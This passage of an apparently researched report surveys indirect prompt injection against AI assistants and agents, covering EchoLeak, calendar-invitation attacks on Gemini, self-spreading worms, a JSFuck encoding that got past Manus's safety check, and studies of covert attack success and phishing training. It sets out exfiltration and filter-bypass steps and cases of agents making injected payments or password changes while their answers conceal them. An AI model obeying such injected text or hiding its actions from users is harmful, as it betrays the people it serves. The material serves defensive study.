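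This is encouraging, but the contestants had a harder task than Gibney did, because leaking the secret would have broken an explicit rule and putting a wrong date in a summary would not. An assistant that protects its owner's passwords against 6,000 emails might still report the wrong invoice amount.

### EchoLeak: an email the user never opened

In all of these cases, the user asked about the email or the inbox. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025, did not need even that. The security researchers at Aim Labs discovered it, and it has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it step by step:

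1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded like a normal request to a colleague. This gets it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, such as what there is to know about a certain project.
3. Copilot searches the employee's emails and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt. The attacker's email is part of it.
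4. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive details it can find into the address of an image and does not mention the email in its answer.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the details reach the attacker's server.

Microsoft had two defences against the last two steps. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes right after the link's text. It missed another form that puts the address at the end, like a footnote. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages. That service passed the request on to the attacker, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

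The email program Superhuman had a similar weakness. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how, when a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, one malicious email made it send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts those forms. A list of approved addresses does not prevent leaks if an attacker can collect data through any site on it. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

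EchoLeak is the most extreme of the attacks on ordinary users because the victim did not choose the content that contained the attack. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page has at least picked the page. The employee here did not open the email, ask about it or perhaps even know it had arrived, so "carrier" hardly describes them. They could have followed every rule from their company's phishing training and still lost the data. There was no sign of the attack in the assistant's answer either, except possibly what looked like a broken image.

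The attacker needed some luck, because Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email while looking for something else. But an email can stay in an inbox for months, and an attacker can send several.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no real attacks that used it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, according to Matsuoka (2026) in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. That seems too strong, because only researchers used it, and Samoilenko had already extracted ChatGPT conversations in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*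 makes the narrower claim that Aim Labs considered it the first zero-click flaw of its kind, which is easier to accept.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. Such a setting would have stopped EchoLeak at the third step. It follows David C's rule on privileges and makes Copilot less useful in the same way.

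### Calendar invitations that waited for a thank-you

Strangers can also send meeting invitations, which many calendars add automatically. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used this against Gemini in attacks made public in August 2025. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and put an instruction in the meeting's title. The instruction took effect after the victim asked Gemini something like "what are my next events?"

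In one demonstration, an invitation made Gemini open the apartment's windows after it had read out the week's events and the user had thanked it. Other invitations made Gemini turn on a boiler, delete an appointment or start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker.

The instruction took effect only after the thank-you because Google had divided Gemini into parts, called agents, and the agent that reads the calendar could not start the one that controls the home. Only a central agent could do that. But the calendar agent passed its results to the central agent, including the meeting title in which a stranger had typed the instruction. The instruction therefore stayed in the conversation, and the central agent acted on it when the user next wrote something.

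Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but it is something they already do several times a day. The user's request leads to the malicious text less directly than a request to summarize an email does, but more directly than in EchoLeak. The user asked about the calendar, which contained the malicious invitation, so it was reasonable for Gemini to read the invitation.

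Unlike EchoLeak's victim, a Google Calendar user has a helpful setting, which lets the calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues suspect that most people never change the default. They also point out Google's warning that the second option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That option doesn't stop known senders, and some of the most likely attackers are people the victim knows, such as a jealous spouse or a boss who wants to find out where an employee is.

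The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scoring method adapted from the car industry. The scores are their own judgement, and they attacked only their own accounts. Google received the report in February 2025, accepted it, and says it protected all users before the research became public. It added more requests for confirmation, stricter checks on links, and software to detect injected instructions. In the same statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

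### When a colleague passes the message on

Several of these defences depend on who sent the message. A company can keep outside email away from Copilot, and a calendar can hold back invitations from strangers. Forwarding weakens both. If a colleague in sales receives a malicious email from a supposed customer and forwards it, the message reaches the next person's assistant from inside the company, even if the colleague never used an assistant.

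This kind of harm seems to be undocumented. No known attack relied on a person forwarding an email, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether assistants trust forwarded text more. The danger follows from how the defences work, but nobody has shown how large it is.

Hidden text may not stay hidden when a user forwards an email. Gibney found that Outlook kept the formatting that hid text when it received and displayed a message, but that its editor stripped such formatting from pasted text. He did not test forwarding. If a mail program removes the formatting but keeps the words, forwarding would make the instruction visible, and the colleague might notice it.

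An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the text visible. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a second study by Gibney, in which forged earlier messages below an email changed the summary. The older messages in a thread are text that the latest sender supplied, so the sender can invent an approval from the recipient's manager. Gibney put the forged messages in plain view, below 30 blank lines or in hidden text. They did not need to contain anything that looked like a command, so the attack is closer to ordinary forgery than to an injected instruction, and a filter that searches for commands to an AI would find nothing. A recipient who reads only the summary may not realise that the approval came from an outsider's email, while one who reads the thread can at least ask the manager.

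Criminals can also exploit people's trust in a sender without a colleague's help. The emails in Barracuda's campaign appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* relays the 0din researchers' warning about newsletters and automated support emails. An attacker who takes over one account at a company that sends such emails could put an instruction into thousands of messages from a sender the readers know.

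An assistant with its own email address faces a different problem when its owner forwards it an invoice with the note "please deal with this". The note is a real instruction from the owner, but the assistant has to guess which of the invoice sender's requests it covers, as in Chang and colleagues' example of the completed report. Irarrázaval's contest does not settle this, because it tested emails that strangers sent directly to the assistant, not emails that the owner forwarded.

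### Messages that forward themselves

Researchers have studied forwarding by assistants much more than forwarding by people. In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, which they described as the first worm aimed at generative AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris II is named after the Morris worm of 1988, which reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then on the network (IT Brew, 2024).

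Morris II was an email containing an instruction that told AI assistants to repeat it. An email assistant stored the message with the rest of the user's mail. When the assistant later drafted a reply to someone else, it looked up related messages, found this one and copied the instruction into the reply, sometimes with personal details from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could spread the instruction in the same way. The researchers made it work with text and images on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and LLaVA, an openly available model.

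The researchers tested the worm on assistants they had built themselves. According to Matsuoka, the tests used 2,000 messages from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron and showed only that such a worm is feasible. By August 2026, nobody had reported one spreading through public email. The worm works only if the assistant sends replies without a person reading them first. Most people still look at drafts before sending them, though that may soon change.

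Later work moved from email to agents that talk to each other. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an instruction that gets an agent to save the instruction in a file it loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent adds the instruction to its messages in shared channels. If another agent hesitates to adopt it, the infected agent follows up with more reasons.

Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an August 2026 demonstration in which Zenity researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page told the assistant to open WhatsApp, where the user was logged in, and send every contact a message asking them to sign up too. A contact who passed that request to a similar assistant would have sent the message to all their own contacts.

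This attack comes closest to the danger of a request from a trusted colleague, because each recipient would have received the request from a friend. But the assistant sent the messages, and the researchers did not test how many friends would have joined in. The attack also got past safety filters that looked only for threats in English. Zenity had told OpenAI about its findings in January. OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas, which it retired that same month.

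### Manus: a warning that came too late

An assistant that cannot always resist malicious emails could still warn the user about them. Manus, an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail and run programs on its own servers, did this in 2026 when researchers from Salt Labs emailed it a hidden instruction. Its answer identified the instruction as malicious. However, the researchers believed that Manus had already begun to follow the email when a safety mechanism flagged the action as dangerous and stopped it.

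They then tried to disguise the instruction so that the mechanism would not recognise it in time. After several attempts, including one with a common encoding called Base64, they succeeded with JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. Manus decoded the text to find out what it contained and ran the code in the process. It notified the owner only afterwards. TechRadar reports that Salt Labs told Meta about the attack through its reward programme for security flaws, and that the attack no longer works.

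Salt Labs's test showed that a stranger's email could run code on Manus's server, but the code was a harmless statement and stole nothing. Even a late warning lets the owner disconnect the mailbox and change passwords, which EchoLeak's victim would have had no reason to do. But a warning cannot recover a file that has already been sent out, so the check has to come before the code runs.

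## What users hand over and what they can notice

The attacks described so far show what an assistant may do with a stranger's text, but not how often users give it such text. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked UK adults about this in June and July 2024. They screened 3,270 people, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 of them (36%) used an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a week. After excluding people who dropped out or answered carelessly, they analyzed responses from 906 weekly users.

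| | At work (601 people) | In free time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the assistant any content | 74.4% | 64.7% |
| Gave it content they had not made themselves | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Let it use other programs | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Gave it outside content and access to programs | 12.0% | 8.3% |

At work, 236 of the 601 people shared content they had not made. Text was the most common kind (33.6%), ahead of documents (21.1%) and images (20%). Any of these people could have unknowingly passed on an attacker's instructions, but the survey can't show how many did. It counted a colleague's spreadsheet the same way as a file from an unknown website, and nobody checked either for injected instructions.

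The 12% who also gave the assistant access to other programs took a greater risk, because an injected instruction could then make the assistant misuse those programs as well as distort its answers.

At least nine in ten people who use AI assistants at work reported never sharing a password, a passport number or bank details with one, although 19% never removed sensitive information from what they entered. Withholding these details protects users less once the assistant can read their email, because it can find login codes there.

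### Skill and worry did not predict the sharing

Grosse and Ebert tested whether they could predict who shared outside content at work from people's ratings of their own skill with technology and chatbots, how long they had used chatbots, and how concerned they were about security and privacy. None of these measures helped predict sharing. A similar analysis of free-time use also missed statistical significance, but narrowly.

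The failed prediction counts against the idea that carriers are mostly naive or careless. It doesn't prove that skill makes no difference, and people may misjudge their own skill. The most likely explanation is that dealing with other people's documents is a large part of office work, and a worried expert receives as many of them as anyone else.

Whether the workplace allowed assistants was the only significant predictor of access to other programs. Employers' rules may therefore affect this risk more than employees' attitudes do.

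These figures are best read as a baseline for 2024. The survey predates Comet, Atlas and Claude Cowork, and it missed people who used an assistant inside another product without realising it. In that survey, 6.3% of work users had connected an assistant to their email. In Menlo's 2026 report, 36% of consumers had given AI agents such access. The two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so the gap does not measure growth, but the true figure has probably risen.

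*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) is a newer survey of software practitioners, who should be more careful than most users. In it, 70.1% said they paid close attention to an agent's permissions, but only 26.2% said they watched which files it read. Someone who watches only the permissions may see the effects of an injected instruction without seeing where it came from.

### Covert and overt success

A user who never inspects the file might still notice the attack in the assistant's answer. Most tests of prompt injection count an attack as successful whenever the assistant carries out the injected instruction, whether or not the user could notice it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) proposes that tests also count what the user can see.

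The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of all test runs in which the assistant carries out the instruction. Lee and colleagues divide it in two. The covert success rate (CSR) is the share of runs in which the assistant carries out the instruction and its final answer gives no sign of it. The overt success rate (OSR) is the share in which the answer does reveal it. Every successful run is one or the other, so:

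ASR = CSR + OSR

In a hypothetical test of 200 runs, an assistant carries out the injected instruction in 50, and its answer reveals this in 20 of them but not in the other 30. The ASR is 25%, made up of an OSR of 10% and a CSR of 15%. The provider then adds a filter, and successes fall to 32, of which 4 are overt and 28 covert. The ASR drops from 25% to 16%, but the CSR only drops from 15% to 14%, so users are almost as likely as before to suffer an attack without finding out.

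Lee and colleagues ran their tests in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They tried several attacks on four models, using 949 combinations of user request and injected instruction. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the attack. In a sample of 500 successful runs, it classed 198 as covert and human reviewers 201, so the automatic count seems reliable.

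Task Shield, one of the defences tested, checks each action against the user's request before the assistant takes it. Against the strongest existing attack, it cut Qwen3's ASR from 37.62% to 11.06% and its CSR from 29.72% to 10.12%. Covert successes therefore fell by about two thirds, a much better result than in the invented example. But nearly all the remaining successes were ones the user could not have seen in the answer.

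### Why the answer leaves the attack out

In one of the banking tests, the user asked how much they had spent in March 2022. Qwen3 looked up the transactions, sent a small payment to the attacker's account, and answered that the total was $1,050. In another run with the same question, the model LLaMA 3.3 changed the user's password to one the attacker had chosen. It told the user that it had updated the password, then gave the total.

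The second user at least has a reason to call the bank, though the attacker already knows the new password. The first user has no reason to act until the payment appears on a statement.

Both assistants worked in a loop called ReAct, in which the model decides on a step, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats until it is ready to answer. The user sees only the final answer, which tends to describe whatever the assistant did last. If the assistant carries out the injected instruction and then returns to the user's question, the answer is about the user's question. The answer is more likely to report the injected action if the assistant stops after carrying it out.

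Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attack runs without any defence. Just under half were covert, meaning the assistant did not mention the injected action to the user. In these runs the assistant usually went back to the user's task (67.70%), though in about a third it stopped after the injected action. It usually stopped there in the overt runs (70.92%).

These percentages alone don't prove that returning to the task causes the silence, so the researchers altered the existing attacks to make assistants return to the task more often. Covert successes rose for every attack and model they tried, in one case from 2.63% to 26.34% of all runs. This can happen without the assistant intending to deceive the user, because it only has to finish the job the user asked it to do.

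An attack that succeeds covertly can still leave the user with a poor answer. Qwen3 completed 89.69% of the users' tasks correctly without an attack, but only 55.22% under the strongest existing attack. A wrong total might make a careful user suspicious, but assistants also make mistakes without an attack, so the user would probably just ask again.

Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3, LLaMA 3.3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which were new when the study came out. They looked only at single requests, not at longer conversations in which a user might notice something later.

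*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer concealed it. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user may miss the deadline.

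The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for this kind of attack, because contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would rarely have this information. But an assistant may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low rate can matter.

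When contestants triggered a harmful action, the attack also passed the check on the final answer about 24% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 53% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Anthropic's three models, those that resisted attacks better also concealed fewer of the successful ones. This did not hold across companies, so a provider can't assume that a model that is harder to attack will also give more revealing answers.

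### Three obstacles to noticing an attack

A user may fail to notice an attack for three different reasons:

- **The text is hidden.** The injected instruction is in white type, in a page's code or in some other place the user cannot see.
- **The effect is hidden.** The assistant does something the user did not ask for, and its answer doesn't mention it.
- **Nobody looks.** The text and its effect are both visible, but the user skips them or sees nothing odd about them.

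A single attack can involve more than one of these. EchoLeak hid its effect, and its email was worded like a normal message, though the victim never had to open it.

Hidden text is the simplest obstacle to understand and the least useful to test on people, because paying closer attention doesn't make white type visible unless it leaves a gap on the page, as Elliott's did. Lee and colleagues tested hidden effects, as did Dziemian and colleagues, but both groups judged the assistants' answers without observing users reading them. Most experiments with people concern the remaining obstacle, in which everything is in plain view.

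### Malicious small print

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, altered pages from 19 real websites, including airline, car rental and health service sites. They asked 39 people in the United States to complete tasks on these pages using an invented person's details. One of each person's tasks included a pop-up privacy policy that contained malicious commands and wording that made it seem legitimate to collect sensitive data the task didn't require.

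Of the 39 participants, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 then entered sensitive information that was irrelevant to the task. The researchers had explicitly told them to avoid privacy violations.

This is strong but unsurprising evidence that people don't read privacy policies. The participants also had little to lose, since they were using someone else's invented data in a study that paid $3. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people trust AI agents' output too much, but the participants did the tasks themselves and didn't supervise an agent or see its output.

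Before and after each task, participants rated how willing they would be to let an AI agent do it for them. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of the six kinds of manipulation in the study. Nobody had told them about the manipulations, so anyone who didn't notice a problem had no reason to change their rating.

The researchers also tested AI agents on the same pages. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the fine print's malicious commands in 74% of cases, and one based on GPT-4o in 67%. OpenAI's Operator did so in only 18%, but it finished fewer than half of those tasks because it kept stopping to ask the user or gave up.

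People miss commands in small print because they skip it, while an agent reads all of it and may treat a command there as part of its job. An attacker can therefore leave an instruction in full view, as long as it is in a kind of text that people have learned to ignore.

People can also see something without finding it suspicious. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative features to shopping sites and other websites, then interviewed 29 participants before revealing what the study was about. When asked about the many pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers, 25 said they believed these came from the websites themselves, because shopping sites normally look like that. The researchers had added sales tricks rather than injected instructions, but an attacker who imitates the usual clutter of a web page could expect the same reaction.

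### Watching an agent on deceptive pages

Some products let users watch an agent work and step in if something goes wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps against dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box for sharing the user's data. The designs they tested contained no injected instructions and were visible to anyone who looked at the right part of the page.

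Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

People avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows 10. The improvement was large for unwanted default settings, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising.

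Operator deserves some of the credit. The researchers had chosen it because it was the best of the six agents they tested at avoiding these designs, and when it worked alone it had stopped at the default setting to ask for confirmation. The participants helped by ending tasks when the agent did something unexpected, often without spotting the manipulation. This defence is crude, but it could also work against injected instructions. For example, a user who sees an assistant open their mailbox during a web search can stop it without knowing why it did so.

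People noticed manipulation slightly less often when they were supervising the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. The interviews help explain the difference. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing steps because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something.

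A user who can't tell why an agent opened a page will also struggle to tell whether it was acting on their request or on text from the previous page. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page itself what the agent has read and which options it considered. This would help most with visible instructions. For hidden ones, the software would also have to display the concealed text.

### Confident checking that misses the fault

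In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who could inspect and test an agent's finished work, whereas the people shown recordings only had to watch. They gave a coding agent and six programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

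The study produced usable results for 71 tasks with such a fault. In 43 of them, the participant handed in the work without fixing the fault. In 34 of those 43, the participant rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, the participant produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they did not understand what it showed.

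Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the UK survey, people's self-rated skill did not predict whether they shared outside content. Knowing a subject well may help people recognise a bad result more than it stops them from taking the risk of sharing such content.

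A visible failure also made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a fault came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks. If it is real, a user who catches one injected instruction may soon go back to trusting the assistant.

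The faults were staged, with no attacker involved, and participants could have found them by reading the code on the screen. The study therefore tests whether people look closely enough, not whether they can discover an effect that the assistant's answer leaves out. When an attack succeeds covertly, the user would often have a harder task, because the evidence might be in a sent-mail folder or a bank account they had no reason to open. The false invoice amounts in Gibney's email summaries are more like the study's faults, since the user could have compared them with the original email.

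*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real attack. It observed 303 people in nine scenarios where a compromised agent deceived its own user, in settings such as healthcare, software development and human resources. People who were aware of a risk often failed to protect themselves. After learning from the experience, more than 90% of those who had perceived a risk said they had become more cautious. But there is reason to doubt such statements, since being aware of a risk so often failed to change what participants did.

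### What could help with each obstacle

Software can deal with hidden text better than users can. It can remove the text before the model reads it, as CIJMG recommends for courts, or show it to the user.

To notice hidden effects, the user needs a record that does not depend on the model's account. Many agents already log every tool they use, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect. A list of only the actions that send, pay, delete or change something might be more practical. In the banking test, a single line recording the payment would have been enough to alert someone who had only asked for a total. The software would have to write that line itself, because the model left the payment out of its answer.

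Getting people to look is harder, because they usually have good reasons not to. Nobody could read every privacy policy, and checking every line of an agent's work would take up the time saved by using it. Organisations have mostly relied on training and warnings. Researchers have tested these in a trial at UC San Diego Health and an experiment with 1,053 testers.

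## Security training: the trial at UC San Diego Health

Most large companies already train their staff to recognise phishing, and some now want to add prompt injection to the same courses. How much this would help depends partly on how well phishing training works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. More than 19,500 employees received simulated phishing emails in ten campaigns over eight months in 2023.

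The employees had two kinds of training. Once a year, everyone had to take an online course of videos and quizzes from the training company KnowBe4, much of it about phishing. The other kind was embedded training, which people see only when they fail a test. About once a month, the hospital sent each employee a fake phishing email. Clicking the link counted as failing and opened a web page.

The hospital had randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950, and each group saw a different version of the page. The control group saw only an error message. The other four groups saw training that was either static or interactive (with questions to answer), with advice that was either general or about the email the person had just clicked on. The hospital varied the order of the emails within each group so that one very obvious or very convincing email would not distort the comparison.

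### The annual course

Everyone had to take the annual course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead checked whether people who had taken it recently clicked less often than people who had taken it long ago, and found no significant difference. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every extra 30 days since the course, whereas they should have risen if the training were useful. Even people who were overdue, having last taken the course more than a year earlier, clicked about as often as those who had finished it in the past month.

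This comparison would miss a permanent benefit, but one is unlikely because earlier studies found that people forget most of what such courses teach within a few months.

### A difference of 1.7 percentage points

Embedded training had a small effect. On average, the failure rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 test emails. In relative terms, trained employees were 9.5% less likely to click. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a 2% lower likelihood of clicking, which is the 1.7-point difference rounded up but could easily be mistaken for the relative reduction.

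The results for six of the ten emails show how much depended on the lure, the story an email uses to get people to click:

| Lure | Clicked in the control group | Clicked in the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
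| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most, in relative terms, with the Outlook login email, which only 1.82% of recipients across all groups clicked on. It made almost no difference to the vacation email, which 30.80% clicked on. A criminal can therefore gain far more clicks by choosing a better story than an employer can prevent with this training. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven test emails before falling for the eighth.

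One likely reason for the small effect is that few people read the training pages. More than half of all visits ended within ten seconds. People closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version. In only 24% of cases did they reach the end and click the button to confirm that they had finished. The training was also shown only to employees who failed the test, about a tenth of the staff in a typical month.

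The 1.7-point difference is an average over everyone in the training groups, including people who had never seen a training page. That makes it the right figure for an employer deciding whether to pay for such a programme, but it may understate how much the page helps someone who reads it.

### People who finished the interactive version

Employees who had completed at least one interactive session were 19% less likely, in relative terms, to fail a later test than others in the interactive groups. The training may not have caused this difference. The hospital randomly chose who would see the interactive page, but employees decided whether to finish it, and those who did may already have been more careful with email.

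Ho and colleagues think that selection doesn't fully explain why people who finished the interactive training did better. If the only reason were that careful people finish what they start, those who finished a static page should have done better too, and they did not. But the interactive version took more effort to finish, because the final button appeared only after the last question. Those who finished it may therefore have been more careful than those who finished a static page. Only a trial that randomly requires some employees to finish the exercise could settle this.

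Among people who completed several static sessions, the odds of failing were 18.5% higher for each additional session. Selection may again be part of the reason, because only people who keep failing tests are offered several sessions. The researchers adjusted for earlier failures, but that may not capture everything that makes a person easy to fool.

The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also did not examine whether training made people report suspicious emails sooner, which an earlier study found to be important.

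### When training backfired and warnings helped

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight test emails. Half of the employees saw an optional training page if they fell for one, for example by entering their password on a fake website. The employees offered training clicked on more test emails than the others (3,593 against 3,087) and more often took the more dangerous next step, such as entering a password (2,730 times against 2,155).

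One possible reason is that some people thought the training page had just saved them from a real attack. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

Two other measures worked much better. The company put a warning above the test emails for two thirds of the employees, chosen at random. The third without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the third who saw a short warning and 1,289 for the third who saw a detailed one. Warnings therefore cut clicks by about two thirds, and adding detail made no significant difference. But the test favored the warnings, because they appeared only on the test emails. A real filter would sometimes flag harmless messages,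 and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. They kept using it throughout the 15 months, and 68% of their reports were correct. About a tenth of the reports on test emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Most employees never reported anything, but a few quick reports may be enough, since the security team can then block the email for everyone else, whereas training that only teaches people not to click has to work on each person.

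### A reminder may matter more than the lesson

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), the same three researchers and two new colleagues tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland received three test emails. Some of those who failed a test saw a training page. Others received only an email warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and the control group received no feedback.

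Among people who had failed early enough to show any improvement, 7.9% of the control group entered their details in response to all three emails, compared with 0.7% of the training page group and 1.5% of the threatening email group. The threat worked about as well as the training, although it didn't teach people how to recognise phishing. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because these percentages represent only about ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the others.

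Interviews with 25 employees supported this finding. Almost none of them had read the training page, and the few who had read it said they already knew the rules. They lacked the time and attention to apply those rules to a full inbox. Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. But nobody in the study received a reminder without a lesson or a threat, so this explanation still needs a direct test. If it is right, it may also explain why training did not help in the 2021 study, where the emails were further apart and a reminder had more time to wear off.

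Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no measurable improvement. Offering a box of chocolates to anyone who reported a phishing email led to neither more reports nor fewer failures. One employee said he reported emails because he had to, whether or not he was offered chocolate.

Some training pages may still be better than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. After clicking and seeing a training page, people were between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next test email, even after the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between employees. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the page from that of the click. But pages that urged people to report phishing, or that explained how such emails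 play on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked the suspicious details in the email made the increase slightly larger. Because there were only 17 campaigns, each with its own page, these differences are a better reason to run a new trial than to choose which training to buy.

### The case for training

Many older studies were more favourable to training. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, a 2021 review, lists trials in which training improved people's performance, often with fewer than a few hundred participants. Ho and colleagues point out that volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on training that employees close after a few seconds. Laboratory studies can therefore show that people are able to learn from the material without showing that they will do so at work.

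In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, who received over 13,000 test emails during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of successful attacks halved within six months.

That is a much larger improvement than at UC San Diego Health, but the companies trained everyone, so the researchers could compare the results only with those from January, before the compulsory training began. The researchers used 31 email templates, with success rates from zero to 36%, so employees could seem to have improved in a month when the emails were just less convincing. The holding company that owned all 20 firms also ran other security courses during the year, so even a real improvement may have had several causes.

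The training industry has made a similar argument with much larger numbers. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 responded to the UC San Diego trial by calling such studies limited and saying that none had tested training done the way his company recommends, with lessons and test emails at least once a month. He said that the share of people who click falls from more than 30% among new customers to under 5%, and that data from 70,000 customers confirm that training works.

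Grimes acknowledged his bias, and his company also supplied the annual course that showed no benefit in the trial. His figures, like those of Tóth and colleagues, lack a randomly chosen comparison group that received the same emails but no training. UC San Diego Health did send test emails about once a month, though most employees had no lesson in a given month. Grimes has a stronger argument when he says that technical defences also let some attacks through. Ho and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but they argue that an organisation with a limited budget would probably gain more from measures such as hardware security keys and password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website.

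### From phishing to injected instructions

No published trial appears to have tested whether training protects people against prompt injection, but companies are already offering it. In January 2025, KnowBe4 was working to add the subject to its courses, according to Fortune's *Cybersecurity leaders scramble to educate employees on generative AI threats* (2025). KnowBe4's *Cybersecurity Awareness Training for AI* now recommends teaching employees about it. The case for such courses rests on an analogy with phishing, which differs from prompt injection in important ways.

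A phishing email is meant for a person, who can check for a wrong sender address or a link that leads somewhere unexpected. The email also has to ask for something, such as a click or a password, and an unusual request is a reason to be suspicious.

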